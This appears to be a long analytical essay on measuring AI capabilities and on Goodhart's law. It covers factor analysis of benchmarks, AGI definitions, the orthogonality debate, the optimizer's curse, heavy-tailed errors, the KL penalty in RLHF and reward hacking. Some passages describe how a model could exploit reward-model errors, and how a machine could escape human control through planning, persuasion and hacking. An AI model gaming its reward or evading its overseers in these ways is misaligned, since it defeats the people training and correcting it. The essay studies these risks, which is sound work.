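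According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, Epoch's index draws on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (those that require a series of actions), knowledge and writing. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The index is therefore an interval scale at best, so it makes no sense to say that one model is 10% more capable than another.

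The estimates rise in roughly a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates, so the index probably measures something real. But the method assumes a single dimension. A model that is excellent at code and poor at writing gets a middling score, and the difference between the two abilities is treated as error. How much this matters depends on how common such models are.

### The common factor and what might cause it

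Language models with uneven abilities seem to be fairly rare. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten popular benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance, more than g, the general factor of intelligence, usually does in people. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance in different data, although up to three factors were larger than random data would produce.

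Earlier studies also found more than one factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that a single factor did not fit the scores on twelve tests well. Its final model had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text).

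A large common factor is weaker evidence of general ability in language models than in people. If children aged five to fifteen took the same tests, and nobody adjusted for age, their reading and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly with each other and even with shoe size, because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer language models have usually had far more computing power and data than older ones. If computing power explained 70% of the variance on each of ten benchmarks, and the rest were unrelated, every pair of benchmarks would correlate at 0.7 and the largest component would account for 73% of the total variance. An analyst would find a strong general factor even though scores would be uncorrelated among models trained with equal computing power.

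The evidence suggests this is part of the explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the comprehension factor in the three-factor study correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In the twelve-test study, however, size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Size is a poor guide to computing power, because developers can train a small model for longer, so we can't tell from either figure how much of these factors would remain after a proper correction for computing power. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) takes release dates into account and notes the further difficulty that researchers rarely run old benchmarks on new models, and new benchmarks did not exist when the old models were released.

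Shared training data could have the same effect. Developers train on much of the same public text, and many models are variants of one another, so 156 models provide much less evidence than 156 unrelated people would. Popular benchmarks also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own result as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

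### Gaps and test conditions

Factor analysis also cannot detect a weakness that every model shares. If no model can remember anything from one day to the next, they all score zero on a test of long-term memory. Identical scores cannot correlate with anything, so adding this test would leave the common factor looking just as strong.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and others, looks for such gaps. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems out of 100 on ten broad abilities from the standard hierarchical theory of human intelligence, each weighted at 10%. The models at the time had very uneven profiles. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that many had no lasting memory and made up for it by rereading very long inputs or searching external files. A system with perfect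 marks for everything else and no memory would score 90%, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows that a system's overall score depends heavily on how its ability scores are averaged. If a system scores 90% on five abilities and 10% on the other five, its arithmetic mean is 50%, its geometric mean is 30%, and its harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses most, is 18%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead recommends a profile that compares a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties. This keeps weaknesses visible, but each faculty still needs an overall score, and someone has to show that the tests measure the intended faculty, such as attention.

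Even a model's score on a single test may depend partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward notes that it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000.

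The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% inside the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. That comparison mixes improvements in the model with improvements in the software around it. Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. A person can solve some problems with a notebook that they can't solve without one, and which condition to test depends on what we want to know.

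### The dispute between Hassabis and LeCun

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people only think of themselves as general, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports his reasoning that people are general across the problems they can imagine, but there are many they cannot.

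Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that he objected to using "general" to mean "human level" (quoted in Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*).

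LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less than they seemed to, because LeCun was talking about how well people do across all possible problems and Hassabis about what people could eventually learn. Both claims can be true, and neither makes intelligence a single quantity. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun later wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), proposes that the field aim instead for systems that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps in human skills. This aim avoids the word "general", but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

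### Whether arguments about AI risk need a single scale

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate goal can be. A very intelligent machine might therefore care only about making paperclips. The name comes from geometry and suggests a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other.

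Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but nobody would rank squirrels as more intelligent than humans.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also doubt that intelligence has only one dimension, but their main objection is that the argument for existential risk uses the word in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this is plausible only for general intelligence, which covers the full range of human abilities and more. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. A generally intelligent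 machine could reflect on its goals and revise them on ethical grounds, as people sometimes do. A chess program, which is only instrumentally intelligent, has no information about the world beyond the board. They still think instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He points out that a machine that wants paperclips can think about ethics, but it would still judge any other goal by how many paperclips would result. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would not switch. He allows for exceptions, such as a threat from a more powerful machine. He also admits that his reasoning fails if there are objective moral truths that any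 sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and obey, though he is sceptical about this.

Häggström's reply answers the charge of ambiguity, because understanding an ethical argument does not imply being moved by it. The reply assumes that the machine has a stable final goal, which real systems may not have. The orthogonality thesis also does not show that dangerous goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers on AI risk for often moving from the mere possibility of such goals to much stronger claims.

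Häggström calls intelligence multidimensional, and counts one agent as more intelligent than another only if it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. By that definition, many pairs of agents can't be ranked, including humans and squirrels. The orthogonality thesis can still be stated without a single scale, as the claim that almost any set of abilities could be combined with almost any goal.

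The premise about control assumes even less, because a machine could escape human control by outperforming people at enough of the tasks that matter for control, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. It could still be worse than people at other tasks, just as humans are worse than squirrels at finding acorns but decide whether to cut down the forest. The idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, similarly depends on machines becoming better than people at one job, designing machines.

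This answers Kelly's objection, but it is not enough to support arguments about risk, because a high score on a general index does not show that a system is good at the particular tasks that matter. One serious weakness might stop it. For example, a machine that forgets everything overnight would struggle to carry out a months-long plan. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that such weaknesses may not last, since better software for keeping earlier work raised the score by 37 points without any change to the model.

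## Choosing the top scorers on an imperfect measure

Suppose from here on that the goal, G, is a single quantity, and that the only difficulty is that nobody can observe it directly. An employer wants the applicant who would do the job best but has only test scores. The score can be written as

M = G + error

The highest scorers on an imperfect measure owe their scores partly to luck, which Manheim and Garrabrant classify as regressional failure. The winner is therefore usually worse than its score suggests, but whether choosing it does harm depends mostly on how often very large measurement errors occur.

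### Normal errors

In the mildest case, G and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Let their standard deviations be σ_G and σ_E. To work out what a score implies about the goal, look for a number b that makes G − bM uncorrelated with M. The covariance of G and M is σ_G², because the error is unrelated to G, and the variance of M is σ_G² + σ_E². So

b = σ_G² ÷ (σ_G² + σ_E²)

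When two quantities are jointly normal, having no correlation makes them independent. G − bM therefore averages zero whatever the score is, and a candidate who scores m has an expected goal of b × m. This b is also the square of ρ, the correlation between the goal and the measure. If we count both in their own standard deviations, the rule becomes simpler:

expected goal = ρ × score

If 1,000 candidates have normally distributed scores on a measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal, the highest score is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer's expected value on the goal is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. At this correlation, the measure's errors have three times the variance of the goal, so on average three-quarters of the top scorer's lead on the measure comes from error.

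The winner is still a good choice. Someone 1.6 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 95% of candidates, and the chance that the winner is worse than average is about 3%. Searching more candidates also helps, since the best of a million scores about 4.9 on the measure and 2.4 on the goal. The gap between score and goal widens as the search grows, but the winner's value on the goal never falls.

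### The optimizer's curse

The gap between the winning option's score and its actual value matters when somebody treats the score as a forecast. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option will usually do worse than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to come first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) applies this to second dates and to supermarket queues that turn out slower than they looked.

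*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, by the blogger lukeprog, quotes a textbook example in which three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others, but it fades slowly as the differences grow. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler fixed in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007)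 after a reader noticed it.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, explains that an analyst who chooses the top scorers on an imperfect measure expects too much from those decisions, though the decisions themselves may still be good. A similar effect, the winner's curse, affects builders who win a contract with the lowest bid, because they have probably underestimated the costs.

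Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with what was known beforehand about options of that kind. With normal distributions this means moving every estimate towards the average:

revised estimate = average + b × (estimate − average)

where b is the same fraction as before. If all the estimates are equally reliable, they all shrink by the same proportion and their order stays the same. If some are less reliable than others, the order can change.

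Suppose the charitable programmes a donor is considering do 10 units of good per £1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. One programme has an estimate of 30 with a standard error of 10, so b is 0.2 and the revised estimate is 14. Another has an estimate of 20 with a standard error of 2.5, so b is 0.8 and the revised estimate is 18. The donor should choose the second, although the first's original estimate was 50% higher.

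This answer depends on knowing how much programmes really differ. If their true standard deviation were 10 instead of 5, the revised estimates would be 20.0 and 19.4, and the first programme would be ahead again. Several readers of lukeprog's post asked where such numbers should come from. As one answer, *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) recommends collecting many similar past studies to estimate how large real effects usually are compared with the noise. That is practical in medicine, where there are thousands of trials, but much less so for a donor comparing malaria nets with research on a risk that has never materialised.

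In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal discusses how the optimiser's curse affects people who rank charities by estimated impact. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, but it multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 to allow for the chance that the original result would not replicate. The simplest check is to estimate the top scorer's value again with new data. The errors in the new data didn't affect the choice, so they don't favour the top scorer.

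### When very large errors are common

Shrinking every estimate by a fixed fraction is correct only when the goal and the errors are normally distributed. A normal error lands more than five standard deviations above the mean only about once in 3.5 million cases. In a power-law distribution, large errors become rare much more slowly as their size increases. If the density of errors of size x is proportional to x^−3.5, errors above 20 are only about six times rarer than errors above 10, and errors above 2,000 are about six times rarer than errors above 1,000. Distributions like this, which produce far more extreme values than a normal or exponential distribution, are called heavy-tailed.

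El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how the shape of the error distribution affects selection. They assume the errors are independent of the goal, keep only the highest-scoring candidates, and examine how the goal's value among those candidates changes as the cutoff gets stricter.

The reason for these results is easiest to see when the goal has a limit, so suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. To score 10, a perfect candidate (G = 1) needs an error of 9 and a worthless one (G = 0) needs an error of 10, so the score favours the perfect candidate only to the extent that errors of 9 are more common than errors of 10. The table shows how many times more likely a perfect candidate is than a worthless one to get a given score, for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, exponential errors with a mean of 1, and power-law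 errors with an exponent of 3.5.

| Score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality, and the top scorers' goal values approach 1. With exponential errors, each extra unit of error is equally improbable, however large the error already is. Once the cut passes 1, making it stricter no longer raises the average goal value of the selected candidates. That value stays at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1, and about 0.58 if the average error is 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further selection is useless but harmless. The Swedish earnings plateau would look much like this if wages were the measure and ability were the goal.

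With power-law errors, the selected candidates' average on the goal first rises as the cutoff rises, because a mild cut removes many poor candidates, and then falls. At very high scores, almost every selected candidate had an enormous error. A bad candidate needed a slightly larger error than a good one to score that high, but the difference hardly matters. In the limit the top scorers average 0.5, the same as people chosen at random, so everything gained by a milder cut is lost. During the decline, candidates with higher scores are worse on average, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation a strong Goodhart's law.

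The goal can have a heavy tail too. A few scientific papers matter far more than the rest, and a few companies produce most of an investor's profit. If both the goal and the errors follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the correlation between the measure and the goal approaches 1 among the top candidates, so the measure works best for the candidates the selector most needs to compare. If the errors have a much heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative, though sometimes only when the selector is extremely selective. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, this happens only when the selector takes about one candidate in four million.

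### How selective one can be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for the smallest fraction of candidates that one can safely select:

smallest safe fraction ≈ √(1/ρ² − 1)

By this rule, someone using a measure that correlates at 0.9 with the goal should take at least the top 49%. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and taking only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any measure of people comes close to that, and employers would be very pleased with a test that correlated at 0.5 with job performance.

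These numbers are alarming mainly because they assume a goal with an upper limit and independent errors with a power-law tail. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives more than 100%, which would rule out any selection, yet with normal errors the best of 1,000 candidates was 1.6 standard deviations above average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have a different formula for normal errors, under which a measure with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the selector takes about one candidate in 50 billion. How selective it is safe to be therefore depends on more than the correlation.

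Even where the assumptions hold, the percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The rule drops a factor that depends on the exponent of the power law. The derivation also uses a variance of 1 for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, when the variance is actually 1/12. Correcting this would probably make the limit several times less strict.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user. Each item is a number, and the user is most satisfied when it is close to the number they currently want. After each item, the user says whether they want the next one to be higher or lower, and the algorithm adjusts. But what the user wants drifts towards what they have already seen, as a crude model of addiction. The goal is the user's total satisfaction over 100 rounds. The measure is the same total, calculated as if the user's wants drifted much more slowly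 than they do.

In a sample of 100,000 algorithms that differed only in how large their adjustments were, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. The highest score on the goal was 56,539. The algorithm with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal.

The scoring formula explains much of this. A round earns 1 ÷ (0.00001 + d²), where d is the distance between the item and what the user wants, so a perfect match earns 100,000 and an item that misses by 0.1 earns about 100. The best total over all 100 rounds is smaller than the reward for a single perfect match, and a slight change in what the user wants can turn a near-perfect match into an ordinary one. Few real measures of satisfaction are that sensitive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice. It does show that the top-scoring candidate can be a terrible choice even when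 the correlation over all candidates is 0.8.

### Errors that depend on the goal

All these results assume that the errors are independent of the goal, which is often unrealistic. For instance, the least skilled investors may also take the largest gambles, so their returns would be the least accurate measure of skill.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the measure's error is independent of the goal. It also redefines the three terms by where the goal ends up. In a benign case, the goal still rises to its maximum, even though its correlation with the measure among the selected candidates shrinks to zero. In a weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. In a strong case, it falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the earlier result for a limited goal and independent power-law errors is only weak, because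 the goal falls to its average rather than its minimum.

If the goal and the error are jointly normal, dependence changes little. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, when a is larger than b, the average goal of candidates who score above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between the goal and the measure. So if the two are positively correlated among all candidates, the goal keeps rising as the cut gets stricter. In this benign case, the correlation among the selected candidates shrinks mainly because their scores cover a narrower range.

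In their strong case, the goal is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for worse candidates. If the density of the errors falls with the cube of their size, starting from a minimum of 1, candidates who score above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001, because only bad candidates are at all likely to have errors that large. Surprisingly, the average goal falls faster as the cutoff rises when the errors have a lighter tail, because in this model a large error is then stronger evidence that the candidate is poor.

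Selection can do unlimited damage if the goal has no minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the measure's errors average zero and have the same variance for every candidate, but have heavier tails for worse candidates. As selection becomes stricter, the chosen candidates' average value on the goal falls without limit. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

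### A penalty for leaving the starting point

Developers of AI systems have a standard precaution against such errors. To train a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to raise that model's score. They usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot's behaviour departs from that of the base model, the version they started with. They hope that the reward model is accurate for ordinary answers, so a chatbot that stays close to them can't exploit the reward model's mistakes.

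The penalty is normally proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

where P(x) is the new model's probability of giving answer x and Q(x) is the base model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty does not guarantee good results if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. There are then models with as high an average reward as one likes, and a divergence as close to zero as one likes, that are no more useful than the base model.

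Suppose that the base model gives an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A second model behaves the same way, except that it gives such answers with probability 10/t. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, whatever t is. If t is 1,000, the second model gives these answers 1% of the time and its divergence from the base model is about 0.15. If t is a million, it gives them once in 100,000 times and the divergence is only about 0.0003. The penalty for diverging therefore shrinks towards zero as t grows, but the gain in reward remains. If the extreme rewards come from errors, users get almost the same answers as they would from the base model, apart from a very rare nonsensical answer with an enormous reward.

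This trick fails when the tail is light. If the probability of a reward above t is e^−t, the same change produces a divergence of about 10 for either value of t, because the base model so rarely gives such answers. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then the best model's usefulness grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

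Independence between usefulness and error matters here as well. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true usefulness is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. A total score of 8 is then far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large error than from an answer that is really worth 8. As selection gets harder, the average usefulness of the top scorers should approach 1, rather than the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because answers near the top of the middling range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. With either limit, harder selection stops helping even though no tail is heavy.

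Proving that such models exist doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow as the penalty weakens, which may leave room for real improvement. They expect trouble mainly when developers fix the divergence at some level, because the easiest way to raise the reward further may then be to make the rare errors more extreme and let ordinary answers get worse.

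They then tested two openly available reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. Its rewards for 30,000 sequences of random text were harder to interpret and might have had a heavy tail. They also searched for text with the highest possible reward, using a method designed to find inputs that break a chatbot's safeguards. The best text scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for the chatbot's own, and the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and add 13 units of divergence.

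So these reward models seem to have light tails. But researchers at OpenAI reported in 2023 that training too hard against a reward model makes answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on usefulness, so that the features that mislead a reward model also make an answer bad. They admit that a better search might still find a heavy tail, and that OpenAI's reward models may differ from the public ones. They conclude that, either way, the penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked as well as it has.

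### Whether anyone can know the tail

We can only learn how the errors are distributed by comparing the measure with the goal, and people mostly use a measure because they can't observe the goal. Even a sample of both may miss the errors that matter. For example, one test record in 10,000 might contain a typing slip that replaces the score with an arbitrary number far above any real one. If an employer checks the test against the job performance of 1,000 people, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains no slip, and the test will look sound. If the employer then picks the highest score out of a million, about 100 slips will rank above every real score, and the person chosen will be of average ability.

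El-Mhamdi and Hoang list this as an unsolved problem, along with finding out whether the errors are independent of the goal. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers need to limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI systems, since nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will break down. They also think that optimisation plausibly harms the goal by default. The first claim is well supported, since a high correlation in ordinary data doesn't guarantee one at the extremes. The second is weaker, because the theorems show that the outcome depends on the tails, and not knowing the tails doesn't make the worst case likely.

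People often know something about how the errors arise. An exam marked out of 100 can't give anyone an error of more than 100 marks, so its errors can't have a heavy tail. If an error is the sum of many small, unrelated influences, it will be roughly normal, at least near the middle of the distribution. Errors that reinforce themselves are more dangerous. If a song reaches the charts by luck, being on the charts brings it more listeners, and its sales can end up far above what its quality would explain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that recommendation algorithms which change their users' tastes produce heavy tails in this way, though they call their discussion speculative.

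Anyone choosing by score can also see the tail of the scores, as Kwa and colleagues could. If it is light, the errors probably have a light tail too, since a heavy tail in the errors would normally appear in the scores. A heavy tail in the scores could come from the errors or from real differences in quality, and the scores alone can't show which.

An employer can also examine the top few candidates more closely before choosing. If the ten highest scorers do no better in a week's trial than people ranked around the hundredth, the measure has probably stopped working at the top. This check needs no theory about tails, but it requires someone who can judge directly how well candidates meet the goal, at least in a few cases, and a trial in which a bad candidate can't do much damage.

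## Maximising a measure that leaves something out

Maximising a measure can do harm even when the measure has no random error, because it may leave out part of what people want. GDP, for example, omits leisure, however accurately statisticians calculate it. How much an omission matters depends on what happens to the omitted part as the measure rises.

### A budget of 12

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine that acts on the person's behalf. The attributes share a limited resource, such as money or attention, so past some point one can rise only if another falls. The machine raises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. As long as an omitted attribute still uses some of the resource, the machine can raise the proxy further by moving that share to the attributes the proxy includes.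 If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

Suppose a town has £12 million for schools, clinics and parks, and the value of its spending, in millions, is

G = ln(schools) + ln(clinics) + ln(parks)

The logarithms mean that each extra pound spent on a service does less good than the one before. The town's planning software maximises a proxy M that adds up only the first two terms.

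| Schools | Clinics | Parks | Proxy, M | Value, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |

The first step spends £4 million that was unspent, so value rises along with the proxy. After that, any extra money for schools and clinics comes from the parks. When each service has £4 million, another pound does the same good in any of them. When the parks are down to £1 million, a pound spent on them would do 5.5 times as much good as a pound spent on schools, but the software keeps moving money from the parks to schools and clinics. As the parks' budget approaches zero, value falls without limit, while the proxy can never exceed 3.58.

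### When value does not fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off, under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns, as in the town, and rising costs can each meet the first condition.

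Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, so each further increase in one of them uses more of the limit than the last. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. This loss of about 30% is serious but far from unlimited harm.

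The fall disappears if the value of the town's spending is the total amount spent. Value then goes 8, 12, 12, 12 along the same path. If a pound spent on parks is worth three times as much as a pound spent on anything else, value goes 16, 20, 14, 12.4, and the fall returns. When value is linear, a partial proxy is therefore safe if it includes the attributes that do the most good per pound.

Value also keeps rising if the services do not compete for money. If the parks have their own £4 million that nobody can transfer, and schools and clinics can each grow to £6 million, maximising the proxy raises value to 4.97. A legal minimum of £2 million for the parks has a weaker effect. The software then stops at £5 million each for schools and clinics and £2 million for parks, where value is 3.91. That is below the best the town could do with £12 million, but well above the starting value.

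### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had found a similar problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one draws attention away from the others.

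Suppose a teacher will happily work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and does not mind how the hours are divided between exam preparation and encouraging curiosity. The school asks for an even split but can measure only test results. If the value of the education is the square root of the hours spent on each, multiplied together, an even split is worth √(20 × 20), or 20. Any bonus for test results gives the teacher a reason to spend every hour on exam preparation. Even if the bonus also persuades them to work 50 hours, the education is worth √(50 × 0), or 0, so the school would have done better with the flat salary.

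This extreme result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours, as the town's services compete for money, and on an education being worthless without some of each. The flat salary also works only because the teacher will encourage curiosity without being rewarded for it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the reward function of an AI system with an employment contract, which can never list everything the employer wants. Human workers partly make up for the gaps because they consider the consequences of doing what their community thinks is wrong. A machine that only maximises its score does not consider those consequences unless somebody designs it to.

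*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, which comes from luck, and its distortion, which is the angle between the measure and the employer's goal. The measure and the goal are each drawn as an arrow whose coordinates show how much a unit of each kind of effort adds. For example, if the goal is learning and the measure is a test score, a unit of good teaching might add 1 to both, while a unit of drilling in exam tricks adds 2 to the score and nothing to learning. The arrow for the goal is then (1, 0), the arrow for the measure is (1, 2), and the angle between them is about 63°.

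Now suppose that each kind of effort costs the teacher half its square, and ignore luck. A teacher who earns b for each point on the test will do b units of teaching and 2b units of drilling. The total gain, after subtracting the cost of effort, is

b − 2.5b²

The best bonus is 0.2, which produces a gain of 0.1. A measure that pointed in the same direction as the goal would allow a gain of 0.5. The ratio of these gains, one-fifth, is the square of the cosine of the angle between the measure and the goal. Any bonus above 0.4 leaves the school and the teacher jointly worse off than no bonus.

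The angle can be large even when the measure and the goal were perfectly correlated in past data. If nothing depends on the scores and nobody drills pupils, scores and learning have a correlation of 1. The angle is still 63° because it depends on how extra effort could affect each of them. Baker uses distortion to explain why measures that seem informative get worse once pay depends on them.

### Relations that hold only in ordinary conditions

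A farmer tries between 0 and 10 kilograms of fertiliser on many plots. The gain in the crop from M kilograms is M − M²/100, with no random error. Over this range, the correlation between fertiliser and crop is 0.9996. The gain reaches its maximum of 25 at 50 kilograms and falls to zero at 100. At 120 kilograms, the plot produces less than it would with no fertiliser.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal failure. Shrinking the estimate towards the average would not correct the error, because it does not come from chance, and a thousand more plots between 0 and 10 kilograms would hardly help. The farmer has to try larger amounts or understand why fertiliser works. Similarly, anyone who tested the town's proxy on its first step would have seen value and proxy rise together.

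In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) think extremal failure is especially worrying because it can come suddenly, with little or no sign of trouble while optimisation is weak. They suggest that, roughly, random error causes problems at low optimisation pressure and extremal failure only at higher pressure, so a method that handles random error won't necessarily prevent extremal failure. In principle, a planner could avoid the problem by assigning a probability to every way the measure might stop tracking value. But a hard search finds the plans that look best according to those probabilities, which are the plans most likely to exploit a risk the planner overlooked.

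### How rarely one reward can replace another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is completely safe to optimise one reward function in place of another. They compare policies, which are rules for what an agent does in each situation. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A pair that is tied under only one of the functions does not count.

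"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot can't partly clean a room. To score higher on this proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of the rewarded rooms, and it can lose at most the value of the kitchen, so the total value to the owner can't fall.

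This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a random half of days. The owner gets 1.5 clean rooms a day on average, and the proxy is 0.5. If the robot instead cleans only the attic every day, the proxy rises to 1 but the owner's average falls to 1.

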